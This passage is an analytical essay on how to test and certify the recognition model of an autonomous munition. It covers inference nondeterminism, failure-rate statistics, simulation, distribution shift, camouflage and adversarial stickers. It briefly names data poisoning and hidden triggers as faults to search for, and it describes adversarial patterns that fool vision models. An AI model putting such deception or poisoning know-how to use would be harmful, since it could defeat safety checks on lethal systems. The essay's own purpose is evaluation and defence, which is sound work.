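Some systems include randomness by design. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, the software then normally draws one token at random, and a setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature zero, it takes the most likely token. Testers can measure this randomness by asking the same question many times at the temperature the system will use in service. The munition's recognition model has no random draw, because the software only compares a score with a threshold.

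Arithmetic is a less obvious source of variation. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a machine keeps only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips split long sums into parts, and how they split them can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together.

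Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a language model gave 80 different answers when it received the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". They differed because the batch size, the number of requests processed together, changed with the load on the server, and this changed the order in which the chip added numbers. The chip gives exactly the same result when it repeats exactly the same computation. When the researchers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers matched.

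These small differences can affect accuracy. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, all at temperature zero. Across these combinations, one model's accuracy on a small set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. On a larger set of 500 problems it was about one point, so the size and difficulty of the first set may explain much of the larger figure. The variation on the first set disappeared with 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits than the usual 16-bit ones.

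Testers can easily miss the effect of batch size on a system's choices. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small language model twice on single inputs and got the same choice at all 32,640 steps. Running the same inputs in batches of 32 changed the choice at 62 steps, or 0.19 per cent, and in every case the two highest scores had been almost equal. In another experiment, they found no differences at any batch size they tried when the inputs were 512 tokens long, but at 384 tokens they found differences for batches of 8 and 16. A tester who used only 512-token inputs would have reported perfect repeatability. Testing only the heaviest load can also miss the effect. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a batch of eight changed one model's answer, but batches of 32 and 128 did not.

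Engineers can remove this variation if they accept a slower system. Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26, while LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent.

The munition processes its own camera's images on its own chip, so it should vary much less than a shared server. But Flaherty warns that graphics chips change speed with temperature and voltage. Two chips sold as the same product can also differ in timing, because the manufacturer may have disabled different regions of each. A hot chip might score every frame it processes correctly but process fewer of them. Since the munition attacks only after several high scores in a row, a skipped frame can change whether it attacks. A thousand bench tests of one unit would miss this, so testers need to try several production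 units, hot and cold.

For the munition, the camera is probably a bigger source of randomness than the chip. Vibration, flickering light and electronic noise make each frame slightly different even when the scene is still, so in flight the model rarely receives the same input twice. Testers can separate the camera's effect from the model's by recording a flight and replaying it. If the replay always gives the same scores and new flights give different ones, the variation comes from the input. Repeated flights measure sensor noise, at least in the weather and light the testers fly in.

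### When a small change flips the result

Sensor noise matters because even a small change in the image can push the model's score across the threshold for attack. If the threshold is 0.90, a drop in the score from 0.901 to 0.899 turns an attack into no attack. Replaying the first image would give 0.901 every time, so testers should look at the scores as well as the decisions and treat scores near the threshold as a warning. Sometimes a small change in the image causes a large change in the score. Durand and colleagues call this local instability and consider it a major way for learned models to fail. A model may score one image at 0.97 and an almost identical one at 0.20, and testers could not predict the second score from the first.

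For small models, software can sometimes prove that no change below a certain size in the pixels will alter the label. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tried to prove this for ten models that read handwritten digits, using 100 images per model. The models differed only in their seeds and had almost identical accuracy. At one size of change, the software found proofs for an average of 54 images per model, with a standard deviation of 29 across models. The software had only five minutes per image, so an image without a proof may still be stable.

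Le and Cao advise against fielding whichever version has the most proofs, because in a second experiment, with images of frost on Mars, a version's results on half the images only weakly predicted its results on the rest. That choice seems reasonable to me only if testers then check the chosen version on fresh images. Durand and colleagues add that such proofs are too slow for realistic aircraft models, and that most cover pixel noise but not, for example, changes in brightness.

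Cummings's evidence for brittleness involves much larger changes. In the simulator pictures from her Technology and Society essay, the algorithm could recognise a vehicle in its normal pose but mislabel it in an odd one. Cummings points out that a bus on its side is rare on an ordinary road but that such poses are typical of a battlefield, which is a good reason to test for them. The pictures don't support her broader statement that deep learning is often unable to cope with "even the smallest perturbation of data", because turning a bus on its side changes most of the image. They also can't give an error rate, because the nine odd poses were chosen to illustrate a problem.

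The method is still useful. Suppose the munition's model mistakes a certain tractor for a troop carrier only when the tractor is filmed from a particular two-degree range of directions. Testers who fly past from 100 random directions have a 57 per cent chance of missing that range. If they simulate the tractor instead, they can turn it one degree at a time and be sure of finding the fault, provided the simulated images are close enough to real ones.

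### Other weapons and the enemy

When several munitions fly together, each one changes what the others film. Two might pick the same tank. The first destroys it, and the second arrives moments later over smoke and a burning wreck, which its model may score differently from an intact tank. If they had arrived five seconds further apart, the second might have broken off and found a tractor. This could happen even if both munitions were deterministic, and testing either one alone would not reveal it. If each munition can be in one of five modes, such as searching or diving, ten munitions have almost ten million (5<sup>10</sup>) combinations of modes, before counting their positions. Repeated group flights can show how much the results vary for one group size and one kind of terrain, but testers will need simulation to explore many others.

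Enemy deception is harder to test for than noise, because enemy crews can choose what the camera films. Noise might produce a misleading pattern once in a million frames, but a crew that discovers the pattern can paint it on every vehicle. Flaherty reports that researchers used cheap printed stickers to make some commercial cars miss real traffic signs or detect signs that weren't there. Many of the cars' systems store the position of a detected sign, which made real signs harder to hide but fake stop signs much easier to create. The munition's rule requiring several high scores in a row has a similar weakness, since it filters out a momentary glitch but not a painted pattern that stays in view.

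A munition may pass every trial against a scripted enemy, however many times testers repeat it. Testers learn more from an opposing team that is free to change its tactics and has a reason to win. Such a team can find weaknesses, but its success rate depends on how much it knows and how long it has, so testers can't treat that rate as the munition's error rate in war.

In the table, "randomness" means variation that repeated trials can measure, and "ignorance" means an undiscovered fault, which may be perfectly repeatable.

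| Source of variation | Randomness or ignorance? | Test that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed used in training | Randomness during training, ignorance once the model is frozen | Train several versions and compare them on unusual images |
| Gaps in the data | Ignorance | Compare the data with the operating envelope and test the missing cases |
| Labelling errors | Ignorance | Have a second team label the test images |
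| Shortcuts | Ignorance | Keep the vehicle and change the background |
| Poisoning | Ignorance, except on the attacker's part | Trace the data to their origin and search for hidden triggers |
| Sampling | Randomness | Repeat the same question at the temperature used in service |
| Arithmetic and chip timing | Ignorance of the exact running conditions, which can look like randomness | Replay one recording on several units, at different loads and temperatures |
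| Sensor noise | Randomness | Repeat flights over the same scene |
| Sensitivity to small changes | Ignorance | Vary angle, light and distance in small steps |
| Several weapons together | Both | Fly groups repeatedly and simulate other combinations |
| Enemy action | Mostly ignorance | Let an opposing team try to defeat the weapon |

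## How many tests a certificate would need

The munition's certificate allows at most one unintended engagement per hundred attacks, with ninety-five per cent confidence. Those two figures determine the smallest number of trials that could support the certificate. A trial is one test attack that the testers score as intended or unintended. Flights on which the munition finds nothing to attack don't count.

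### Counting clean attacks

Suppose the true rate of unintended engagements is p and the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances in the next. Each attack then goes as intended with probability 1 − p, and n attacks in a row all do so with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A weapon slightly worse than its limit could still have a lucky run. To claim ninety-five per cent confidence, the testers need enough trials that such a run would happen at most 5 per cent of the time:

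> (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the number of trials is about 3/p. For a limit of one in a hundred, the exact formula gives 299 attacks without a failure.

A failure during the test doesn't rule out the claim, but it makes the claim more expensive. A bad weapon could now pass with no failures or with exactly one, and the two probabilities together must not exceed 5 per cent:

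> (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> + np(1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup> ≤ 0.05

| Limit on unintended engagements | Attacks needed with no failures | Attacks needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

Testers have to choose the number of test attacks before they start. Suppose they plan 299 attacks, see one failure, and decide to continue to 473. A weapon with a true failure rate of one in a hundred then gets a second chance, so it will pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

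A weapon that meets the standard can still fail these tests. A munition with a true failure rate of one in 200, half what the certificate allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 attacks without a failure. In the 473-attack test, which allows one failure, its chance of passing rises to 32 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing the shorter test, it would need a true failure rate of about one in 2,800. A manufacturer therefore has to build a weapon much better than the certificate requires, or pay for a longer test.

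At five attacks a day, 299 attacks take two months and 29,956 take more than 16 years. Even if the certificate's limit stays at one unintended attack in a hundred, the munition may need the larger number of tests for how it responds to civilian vehicles. In the harvest example, it filmed ten thousand civilian vehicles and made 90 intended attacks. To keep unintended attacks below 1 per cent of the total there, it could attack no more than about one civilian vehicle in 11,000. To show a rate of even one in 10,000, testers would have to put 29,956 civilian vehicles in front of the camera without triggering an attack. Filming a tractor costs far less than flying an attack, but testers couldn't meet the requirement by filming the same tractor 29,956 times.

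### Showing that a weapon is better than people

Cummings's requirement that a weapon outperform people in similar circumstances usually takes more trials, because the testers have to measure the human error rate as well. For two error rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of trials on each side is

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 gives the test at most a 5 per cent chance of declaring a difference, in either direction, when there is none. The 0.84 gives it an 80 per cent chance, known as its power, of detecting a real difference of this size. If human crews make mistakes in 5 per cent of attacks and the munition in 4 per cent, the testers need about 6,700 attacks by each.

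The gap between the two error rates affects the number of attacks most, because the formula squares it. If the munition's error rate were 2.5 per cent, about 900 attacks per side would be enough, and at 1 per cent about 280 would. The same proportional improvement is harder to prove when human crews make fewer errors. If people err in 1 per cent of attacks and the munition in 0.8 per cent, again an improvement of one-fifth, the test needs about 35,000 attacks per side.

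### Lessons from aircraft and cars

Aviation engineers met this problem long before learned models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

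Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the common faults appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a command and control system. When its estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units, total testing time was 22 times that estimate. When the estimate reached 1,054 units, total testing time was 71 times the estimate. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except another long run without failures.

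The munition's certificate is still possible despite these results, because one failure in a hundred attacks is a far looser limit than one in a billion flights. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because armed forces accept some risk from complex technology in return for protection from the enemy. But the same arithmetic rules out proving a limit of one in a million by test attacks alone, because that would take about three million attacks without a failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but states that it can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

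*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing a 20 per cent improvement on human drivers, with 80 per cent power, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

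Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven almost the shorter distance, 275 million miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) puts its total at 271 million driverless miles. The 275 million figure assumes that nobody dies, however, and Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious-injury crashes. On that combined measure, Waymo (2026) reports 94 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers over 220 million miles, or about three where people would have had about 50. Proving a difference that large takes much less driving than proving the 20 per cent difference Kalra and Paddock used as their example.

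Independent evidence supports a large improvement. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) puts the rates at 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Some of Waymo's local figures are weaker evidence. In Atlanta, its cars had no serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 1.2, but cars no safer than people would also have none about 30 per cent of the time.

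Waymo collected these miles by carrying passengers after putting its cars into service. The cars also drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). An army at peace has no similar supply of real attacks to count, and it may next fight in places that its tests didn't cover.

### Trials that resemble real use

The 3/p rule assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the conditions the weapon will meet in service. In the harvest example, a different mix of vehicles broke that assumption, and smoke or weather can break it too. If the munition makes unintended engagements in 0.2 per cent of attacks in clear air and 5 per cent of attacks through smoke, testing only in clear air would not reveal the higher rate, however many attacks the test included. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another,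 and that in 1993 nobody could calculate its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

Trials may also be less independent than they look. Suppose the testers fly 30 attacks a day for ten days, 300 in all. Attacks on the same day share the weather, the fields and many of the vehicles, so their results will tend to agree. If the correlation between same-day attacks is a modest 0.1, the correction that survey statisticians use reduces the 300 attacks to the equivalent of about 77. With no failures, 77 attacks support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about one in 26. If every attack succeeds, the testers can't estimate the correlation from the results, so they have to assume a value or spread the attacks over more days and places.

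No correction of this kind works against an enemy who adapts, because the enemy can make the situations that the munition handles badly more common. A farm trailer carrying a long pipe, which the model mistakes for a tank, might cause one unintended engagement in 500 test attacks, but far more once enemy crews leave such trailers along every road. The certificate's exclusion for purpose-built decoys would not cover these trailers, because they and their pipes are ordinary equipment.

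Porter and colleagues recommend measuring how quickly an opponent can find and exploit a weakness, and how quickly one's own side can counter it. If enemy crews need three weeks to find a new trick and a fresh test of 299 attacks takes two months, testers will always certify the weapon against tactics the enemy has already replaced.

### A million combinations

Testers can't practically avoid sampling by trying every combination of conditions. Ten conditions, such as light, ground cover, vehicle type, camouflage and viewing angle, with four levels each, produce 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, combinations. At five attacks a day, trying each combination once would take about 575 years. Even then, one success would be little evidence of the failure rate in that combination.

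Certifying the average failure rate doesn't require testing every combination. If the testers can draw attacks at random from real use, 299 trials without a failure support the limit of one in a hundred, however many combinations exist. But a munition can meet that limit and still fail every time in one particular combination. If that combination makes up one attack in a thousand, 299 random trials have a 74 per cent chance of missing it.

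Designed experiments are a compromise. The testers change many conditions together according to a plan, rather than one at a time, so that each flight gives information about all of them. Ten conditions with four levels each give 720 possible pairs of levels from different conditions. A standard plan of 64 flights includes every pair exactly four times. It would therefore test low sun with wet ground, in case low sun is a problem only when the ground is wet.

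Designed experiments work best when a few conditions, alone or in pairs, explain most of the results. That is often a reasonable assumption for an engine, whose performance changes smoothly with temperature. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that software can fail on particular, unobvious combinations of events without gradually declining first. A learned model can fail in the same way. A designed experiment may therefore miss a fault that needs three conditions at once, such as low sun, wet ground and a steep dive.

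The 64 flights also don't give a failure rate for real use, because the plan puts a quarter of them in each kind of weather, however common it is. To estimate that rate, the testers must reweight the results by how often each condition will occur, and in war those frequencies are partly guesses.

### A thousand copies of the same mistake

Suppose an army launches 1,000 munitions a day, each with a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong thing. If their errors are independent, between four and sixteen will usually fail each day. But the munitions all run the same model, with the same weights. If their errors depend only on conditions they share, such as a new kind of trailer filling the roads, then none will fail on 99 days in a hundred and all 1,000 will fail on the other day. The average is ten failures a day in both cases, so a certificate that states only an average rate would allow either.

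Real munitions would fall somewhere in between, since their cameras see different scenes and produce different noise. Still, launching 299 copies over the same farm on one afternoon could provide little more evidence than a single trial. The certificate could also limit the number of unintended engagements in one operation, but proving that the munitions meet this limit would take many separate operations.

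An army could instead train several models and give each to part of the fleet, or put two in every munition and attack only when both agree. If two models each make mistakes on 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, and those mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about one vehicle in 10,000. Joint mistakes are more common if both models tend to fail on the same vehicles. Suppose all the mistakes occur among the hardest tenth of vehicles, where each model is independently wrong 10 per cent of the time. Each still has an overall error rate of 1 per cent, but both are wrong about one vehicle in 1,000.

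Experiments with ordinary software support the more pessimistic figure. Butler and Finelli describe one in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Shared training images are another source of joint failures, because any gaps in the images affect every model trained on them. Two models may still be safer than one, but the testers would have to measure by how much.

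### What simulated attacks can add

A computer can run a million simulated attacks in less time than an army needs to fly 299 real ones. Butler and Finelli calculated how much this speed could help in principle. If each test took a tenth of a second, a system that received ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing to meet their aviation standard, while one that received a single input a day would need about 16 months. They doubted that many real systems would benefit, because systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and someone still has to check whether each answer is right. Simulation makes that check easier because the simulator already records which vehicles are tanks.

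The difficulty is showing that the simulator is realistic enough. Testers can fly real attacks, rebuild each one in the simulator and compare the results. Suppose they do this 299 times, every real attack goes as intended, and the simulator always gives the same result. They can then be 95% confident that the simulator is wrong about at most one attack in 100. Even if the munition then makes a million simulated attacks without a failure, its real failure rate could still be close to one in 100, because the failures might be the cases the simulator gets wrong. The 299 real attacks alone had already established that limit. To support a limit of one in 10,000 this way, testers would need 29,956 matched pairs.

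Testers can learn more by comparing the scores the model gives each frame, not just the final results. They can check whether real and simulated images of the same vehicle receive similar scores from many angles. If the scores rarely differ by more than 0.02, a tractor that scores 0.3 in simulation, against a threshold of 0.9, would probably also score below the threshold in reality. This holds only if the differences are similarly small in untested scenes. It fails for kinds of vehicle that are missing from the simulator, and if engineers built the simulator from the same images as the training set, the model and the simulator may lack the same vehicles. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that some systems are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly.

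American policy on simulation is still changing. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined the use of digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep matched to a particular real system. It found that test policies for the programmes that take most weapons spending largely left out digital twins and other practices of leading companies. By March 2026 the Pentagon had completed none of the 13 changes GAO recommended, and it expected to finish some only in January 2028. GAO's main concern was faster delivery, and digital twins could well speed up the search for faults without being accurate enough to certify a low error rate.

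### Looking for rare failures

Simulation is more convincing when testers use it to find failures than when they use it to show there are none. If the munition mistakes a tractor for a tank in simulation when the sun is low and the road is wet, testers can confirm the failure with a few real flights, even if the simulator is wrong about many other things. Software can help find such failures by starting with scenes that score close to the threshold and changing them step by step until the munition attacks. Ellis and colleagues mention one such aid, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which its developers proposed for choosing relevant tests when there are too many to run.

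Testers can sometimes use a targeted search for failures to estimate how often they would occur. Suppose low sun on a wet road occurs in one attack in 1,000, and the munition makes a mistake in 1 per cent of those attacks. Random simulation would produce about one such mistake in every 100,000 runs. If the testers instead simulate 5,000 attacks in those conditions, they should see about 50 mistakes. They then multiply the 1 per cent error rate by the one-in-1,000 frequency to get one such mistake in 100,000 attacks. Statisticians call the general method importance sampling. It saves a great deal of testing for faults that depend on the weather, because testers can look up how often the relevant conditions occur. It can't give a rate for a trick that the enemy can repeat at will, because the trick has no stable frequency.

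A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret because its runs are neither independent nor typical of real use. The zero-failure formula therefore can't turn 3,000 unsuccessful attempts to make the munition fail into an upper limit of one in 1,000 on its failure rate. The result is more reassuring if the same search can find faults that someone has planted in the model.

### Counting earlier evidence

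Testers usually have some evidence before trials begin, such as flights of an earlier version of the munition or experience with the company's other products. Bayesian statistics lets them use this evidence to assign probabilities to a range of plausible failure rates, which they then update after every trial. If they treat the earlier evidence as equal to 200 attacks without a failure, they need only about 100 more such attacks to reach ninety-five per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a hundred.

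Old evidence reduces the new testing required only by as much as evaluators credit it, so they need to justify that credit. Since retraining can change how a model handles unusual images, trials of an earlier model deserve much less than full weight. Littlewood and Strigini show how little a short test adds to the confidence evaluators started with. In their example, someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, must believe before testing that the chance is already close to even.

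A manufacturer's good record adds less confidence than it might seem to. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that, without any other information, the next product after n successes in n attempts has a chance of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful weapons in a row, the eleventh would have a 92 per cent chance, provided it was similar to the other ten. They found that combining a good record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, though not dramatically more.

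The gradual release that Regan and Davidovic recommend could supply new evidence, so testers needn't rely as heavily on existing evidence. Porter and colleagues propose that a system still under supervision record what it would have done with more freedom. A munition that only pointed out vehicles to an operator could log every attack it would have made, in real weather and against real camouflage. Logging three thousand decisions would cost much less than carrying out three thousand attacks, and would be more realistic than testing on a range. Someone would still have to identify each vehicle, and operators who see the munition's suggestion may simply agree with it. If the checkers can identify only easily recognised vehicles, the log will leave out many of the cases in which the munition is most likely to be wrong.

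## When the battlefield differs from the tests

Results from test attacks apply only to the conditions of the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Machine learning relies on the two being alike, and performance often falls when they aren't, as Ngu, Taparia and Bastian point out in *Multiple Distribution Shift* (2025). To study this drop, they simulated aerial images in six kinds of weather, trained a model on each kind and tested the models on mixtures.

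Objects on the battlefield can look different from those in the munition's tests. Snow may cover a vehicle's hull, its crew may weld a cage over the turret, or a shell may tear off a track. *SULAND v2* (2026), a dataset for finding landmines from drones and ground robots, lists soil, vegetation, shadows, camera viewpoint, season and location among the things that can change a mine's appearance. It also notes that few studies have tested mine detectors under such changes.

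The proportions can change while every object looks the same as before, as in the harvest example. The meaning of a cue can also change. A civilian lorry that carried grain last month may now carry soldiers, and a friendly crew may now be driving an enemy tank it captured yesterday. The munition would correctly classify the captured tank as an armoured vehicle and attack it.

People can also be misled when a building's status changes. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile struck a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times. The building had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated it from the rest, sometime between 2013 and 2016. Sources told CNN that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school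 strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials blamed people for the error. The strike was therefore a mistake in the choice of target, like the bombing of the Chinese embassy, and isn't evidence against learned recognition.

### The same model with fewer tanks

Suppose a frozen model flags 95 per cent of armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other objects. Testers try it on a range where half the objects are armoured vehicles, but an army then uses it where only one in 100 is.

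| Out of 10,000 objects | On the range | In the field |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 4,750 | 95 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are right | 97.9% | 32.4% |
| Share of all objects classified correctly | 96.5% | 98.0% |

The model's two rates are the same in both places, but in the field it has 9,900 chances to make a false alarm and only 100 chances to be right. Bayes' rule gives the result for any mixture:

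> odds that a flag is right = (armoured vehicles ÷ other objects) × (0.95 ÷ 0.02)

The second bracket equals 47.5 as long as the model's two rates stay the same. On the test range, the first bracket is 1, so there are 47.5 correct flags for each wrong one. In the field, the first bracket is 1/99, so there is about one correct flag for every two wrong ones.

The last row of the table shows why overall accuracy is a poor figure to put in a certificate. Overall accuracy rises in the field because most objects there are easy for the model to classify. Confidence scores are misleading in a similar way. If 93 per cent of the objects that score 0.93 on the range are armoured vehicles, only about 12 per cent of the objects with that score in the field will be.

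Engineers can raise the threshold. If the model then flagged 80 per cent of armoured vehicles and 0.1 per cent of other objects, 89 per cent of its flags in the field would be right. That is a big improvement, but if every flag leads to an attack, it still falls well short of the 99 per cent the munition's certificate requires.

### Reusing old test results

If testers know how the proportions have changed, they can often correct the old results without flying again, using the same reweighting as after a designed experiment:

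> expected error rate = sum of (share of attacks in a condition × error rate in that condition)

Suppose the munition made unintended engagements in 0.2 per cent of test attacks in clear air and 3 per cent in haze. If nine attacks in ten take place in clear air and the rest in haze, the expected rate is 0.48 per cent, within the certified limit. If six in ten take place in haze, the expected rate is 1.88 per cent, which exceeds the limit.

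The method needs enough trials in each condition. If the testers flew only five attacks in haze and saw no errors, they could be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate in haze is below about 45 per cent. Giving more weight to such an uncertain result makes the whole estimate nearly worthless.

If the testers flew no attacks in snow, they have no error rate for snow to put in the formula. If snow accounts for 5 per cent of attacks in the field, it could add anything from nothing to five percentage points to the overall error rate. The testers can either fly in snow or exclude it from the operating envelope. Cummings argued in Technology and Society that it is in the nature of war that systems meet situations they have never encountered, which suggests that the untested share of attacks will often be large.

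Reweighting test images can't correct for a change in what the images mean either. Testers could relabel their old images if every lorry on a road now carried soldiers, but if only some do and they look like the rest, no set of weights will separate them.

### When the enemy causes the shift

The simplest way for an enemy to cause a shift is to hide its vehicles. The model then misses more of them, and a larger share of its flags are wrong. Suppose nets and branches cut the detection rate in the field example from 95 per cent to 45. The munition now flags 45 armoured vehicles and still flags 198 other objects, so the share of flags that are correct falls from 32 per cent to 19. Each flight is no more dangerous to civilians in the area than before, but it is much less useful to the army.

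Decoys lead the model to make more wrong flags. If the enemy puts out 100 dummies and the original model flags 80 of them, only about a quarter of all flags are right. An attack on a dummy in an empty field wastes a munition and hurts nobody, although it counts as an unintended engagement. Testers should record such attacks separately from attacks on occupied tractors, since readers couldn't tell from a combined rate how many people were at risk.

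An adversarial pattern is designed to make a model give the wrong answer, often while a person still recognises the object. The stickers that fooled cars' sign detection are one example, and Cummings's essay also cites a demonstration against face recognition. These demonstrations show that the weakness exists, but they don't measure how often an attack would succeed against a camera in a diving munition, where mud, distance and a changing angle could spoil the pattern.

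The enemy can also deceive the people who decide where to send the weapon. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls that his first mission in the Pokrovsk command post in January 2025 was to make a fake radio call because Russian forces were listening. If a false report of tanks leads an operator to draw the box around a village with no tanks in it, every flag there will be wrong, however good the model is.

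Even an enemy who changes nothing will become harder to find. Suppose 800 tanks stand in the open, where the munition detects 95 per cent, and 200 are under nets, where it detects 40 per cent. In the first wave it detects 840 tanks, or 84 per cent. If the army destroys all of those, 40 tanks remain in the open and 120 under nets. If the detection rates stay the same, the munition will detect only 54 per cent of the remaining tanks in the second wave. The first wave's results would overstate how well the munition works in the second because most of the easy targets are gone.

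### Experiments on military and aerial images

A detector can perform much worse when vehicles look different from those in its training data. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how well it located and named vehicles, the detector scored 86.6 on 190 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. Foliage lowered the score most, followed closely by netting.

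Most of the photographs were ground-level close-ups in which the vehicle remained clearly visible, and the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Labelling is easier for the munition, which needs only the category "armoured vehicle", but it has the added difficulty of detecting the vehicle from the air. The 30-point drop is therefore good evidence that camouflage matters, but a poor estimate of how much it would affect the munition.

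Stein and colleagues then used image-editing software to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs. The best mixture raised the score on real camouflage to 69.9, recovering less than half the loss, without hurting performance on uncamouflaged vehicles. The gains were on foliage and netting. On multi-spectral camouflage, material meant to defeat several kinds of sensor, the score fell from 75.4 to 70.9, which could be chance. Adapting the editing software to real examples of that material raised the score on it to 79.8, but the overall score on camouflaged vehicles was then only 64.9. Engineers can therefore prepare a model for camouflage they expect, but doing so doesn't necessarily help with other kinds.

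In *Beyond Benchmarks*, another TNO team (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose image model, without further training, on 289 images of vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The model identified the vehicle correctly in 81 per cent of images from the first video, 45 per cent from the second and 88 per cent from the third. The team attributes the variation to video quality. A tester who had only the first and third videos would have expected more than 80 per cent accuracy on the second. Images from the same video share a camera and often a scene, so the results are closer to three observations than to 289, and the model was not built for a weapon.

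A model's accuracy can fall when its images come from a new source, even without war, camouflage or bad weather. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three models to classify scenes in aerial photographs, then tested them on two collections from other sources, using only categories that the collections shared. Accuracy fell in every test, in the worst case from 98.2 to 84.4 per cent, or nearly nine times as many errors.

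### The Air Force's "90 per cent" model

People arguing about AI targeting still cite an American example from 2021, usually describing it as a system that was supposed to be right 90 per cent of the time but was right 25 per cent of the time. The example comes from a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) carried the headline in its December news round-up.

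Simpson described an experimental program that had learned from images of a single surface-to-surface missile, seen at an oblique angle. The Air Force then tested it on images from another sensor, taken from almost directly above, in which it had to find several missiles. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", though its confidence in its answers was 90 per cent. Defense One gives no measured success rate for the original view, so the story doesn't show that accuracy fell from 90 per cent to 25.

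Later retellings have moved further from the original account. Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", although Defense One describes a test. Simpson's figure was plainly approximate, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell from this account which of them caused the low score. The program's high confidence is the more useful part of the story, because if the munition's model behaved the same way, a threshold of 0.9 would let many of its mistakes through.

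Some figures for Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, are also dated. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy at roughly 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. The Kyiv Independent, also citing Bloomberg, gives the same 60 and 84 per cent for recognising tanks, and 30 per cent for snow. Neither account gives the number of images or the false-alarm rate, and without the latter even a reader who trusts the 60 per cent can't work out how many of Maven's flags were right.

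### Reports from Ukraine

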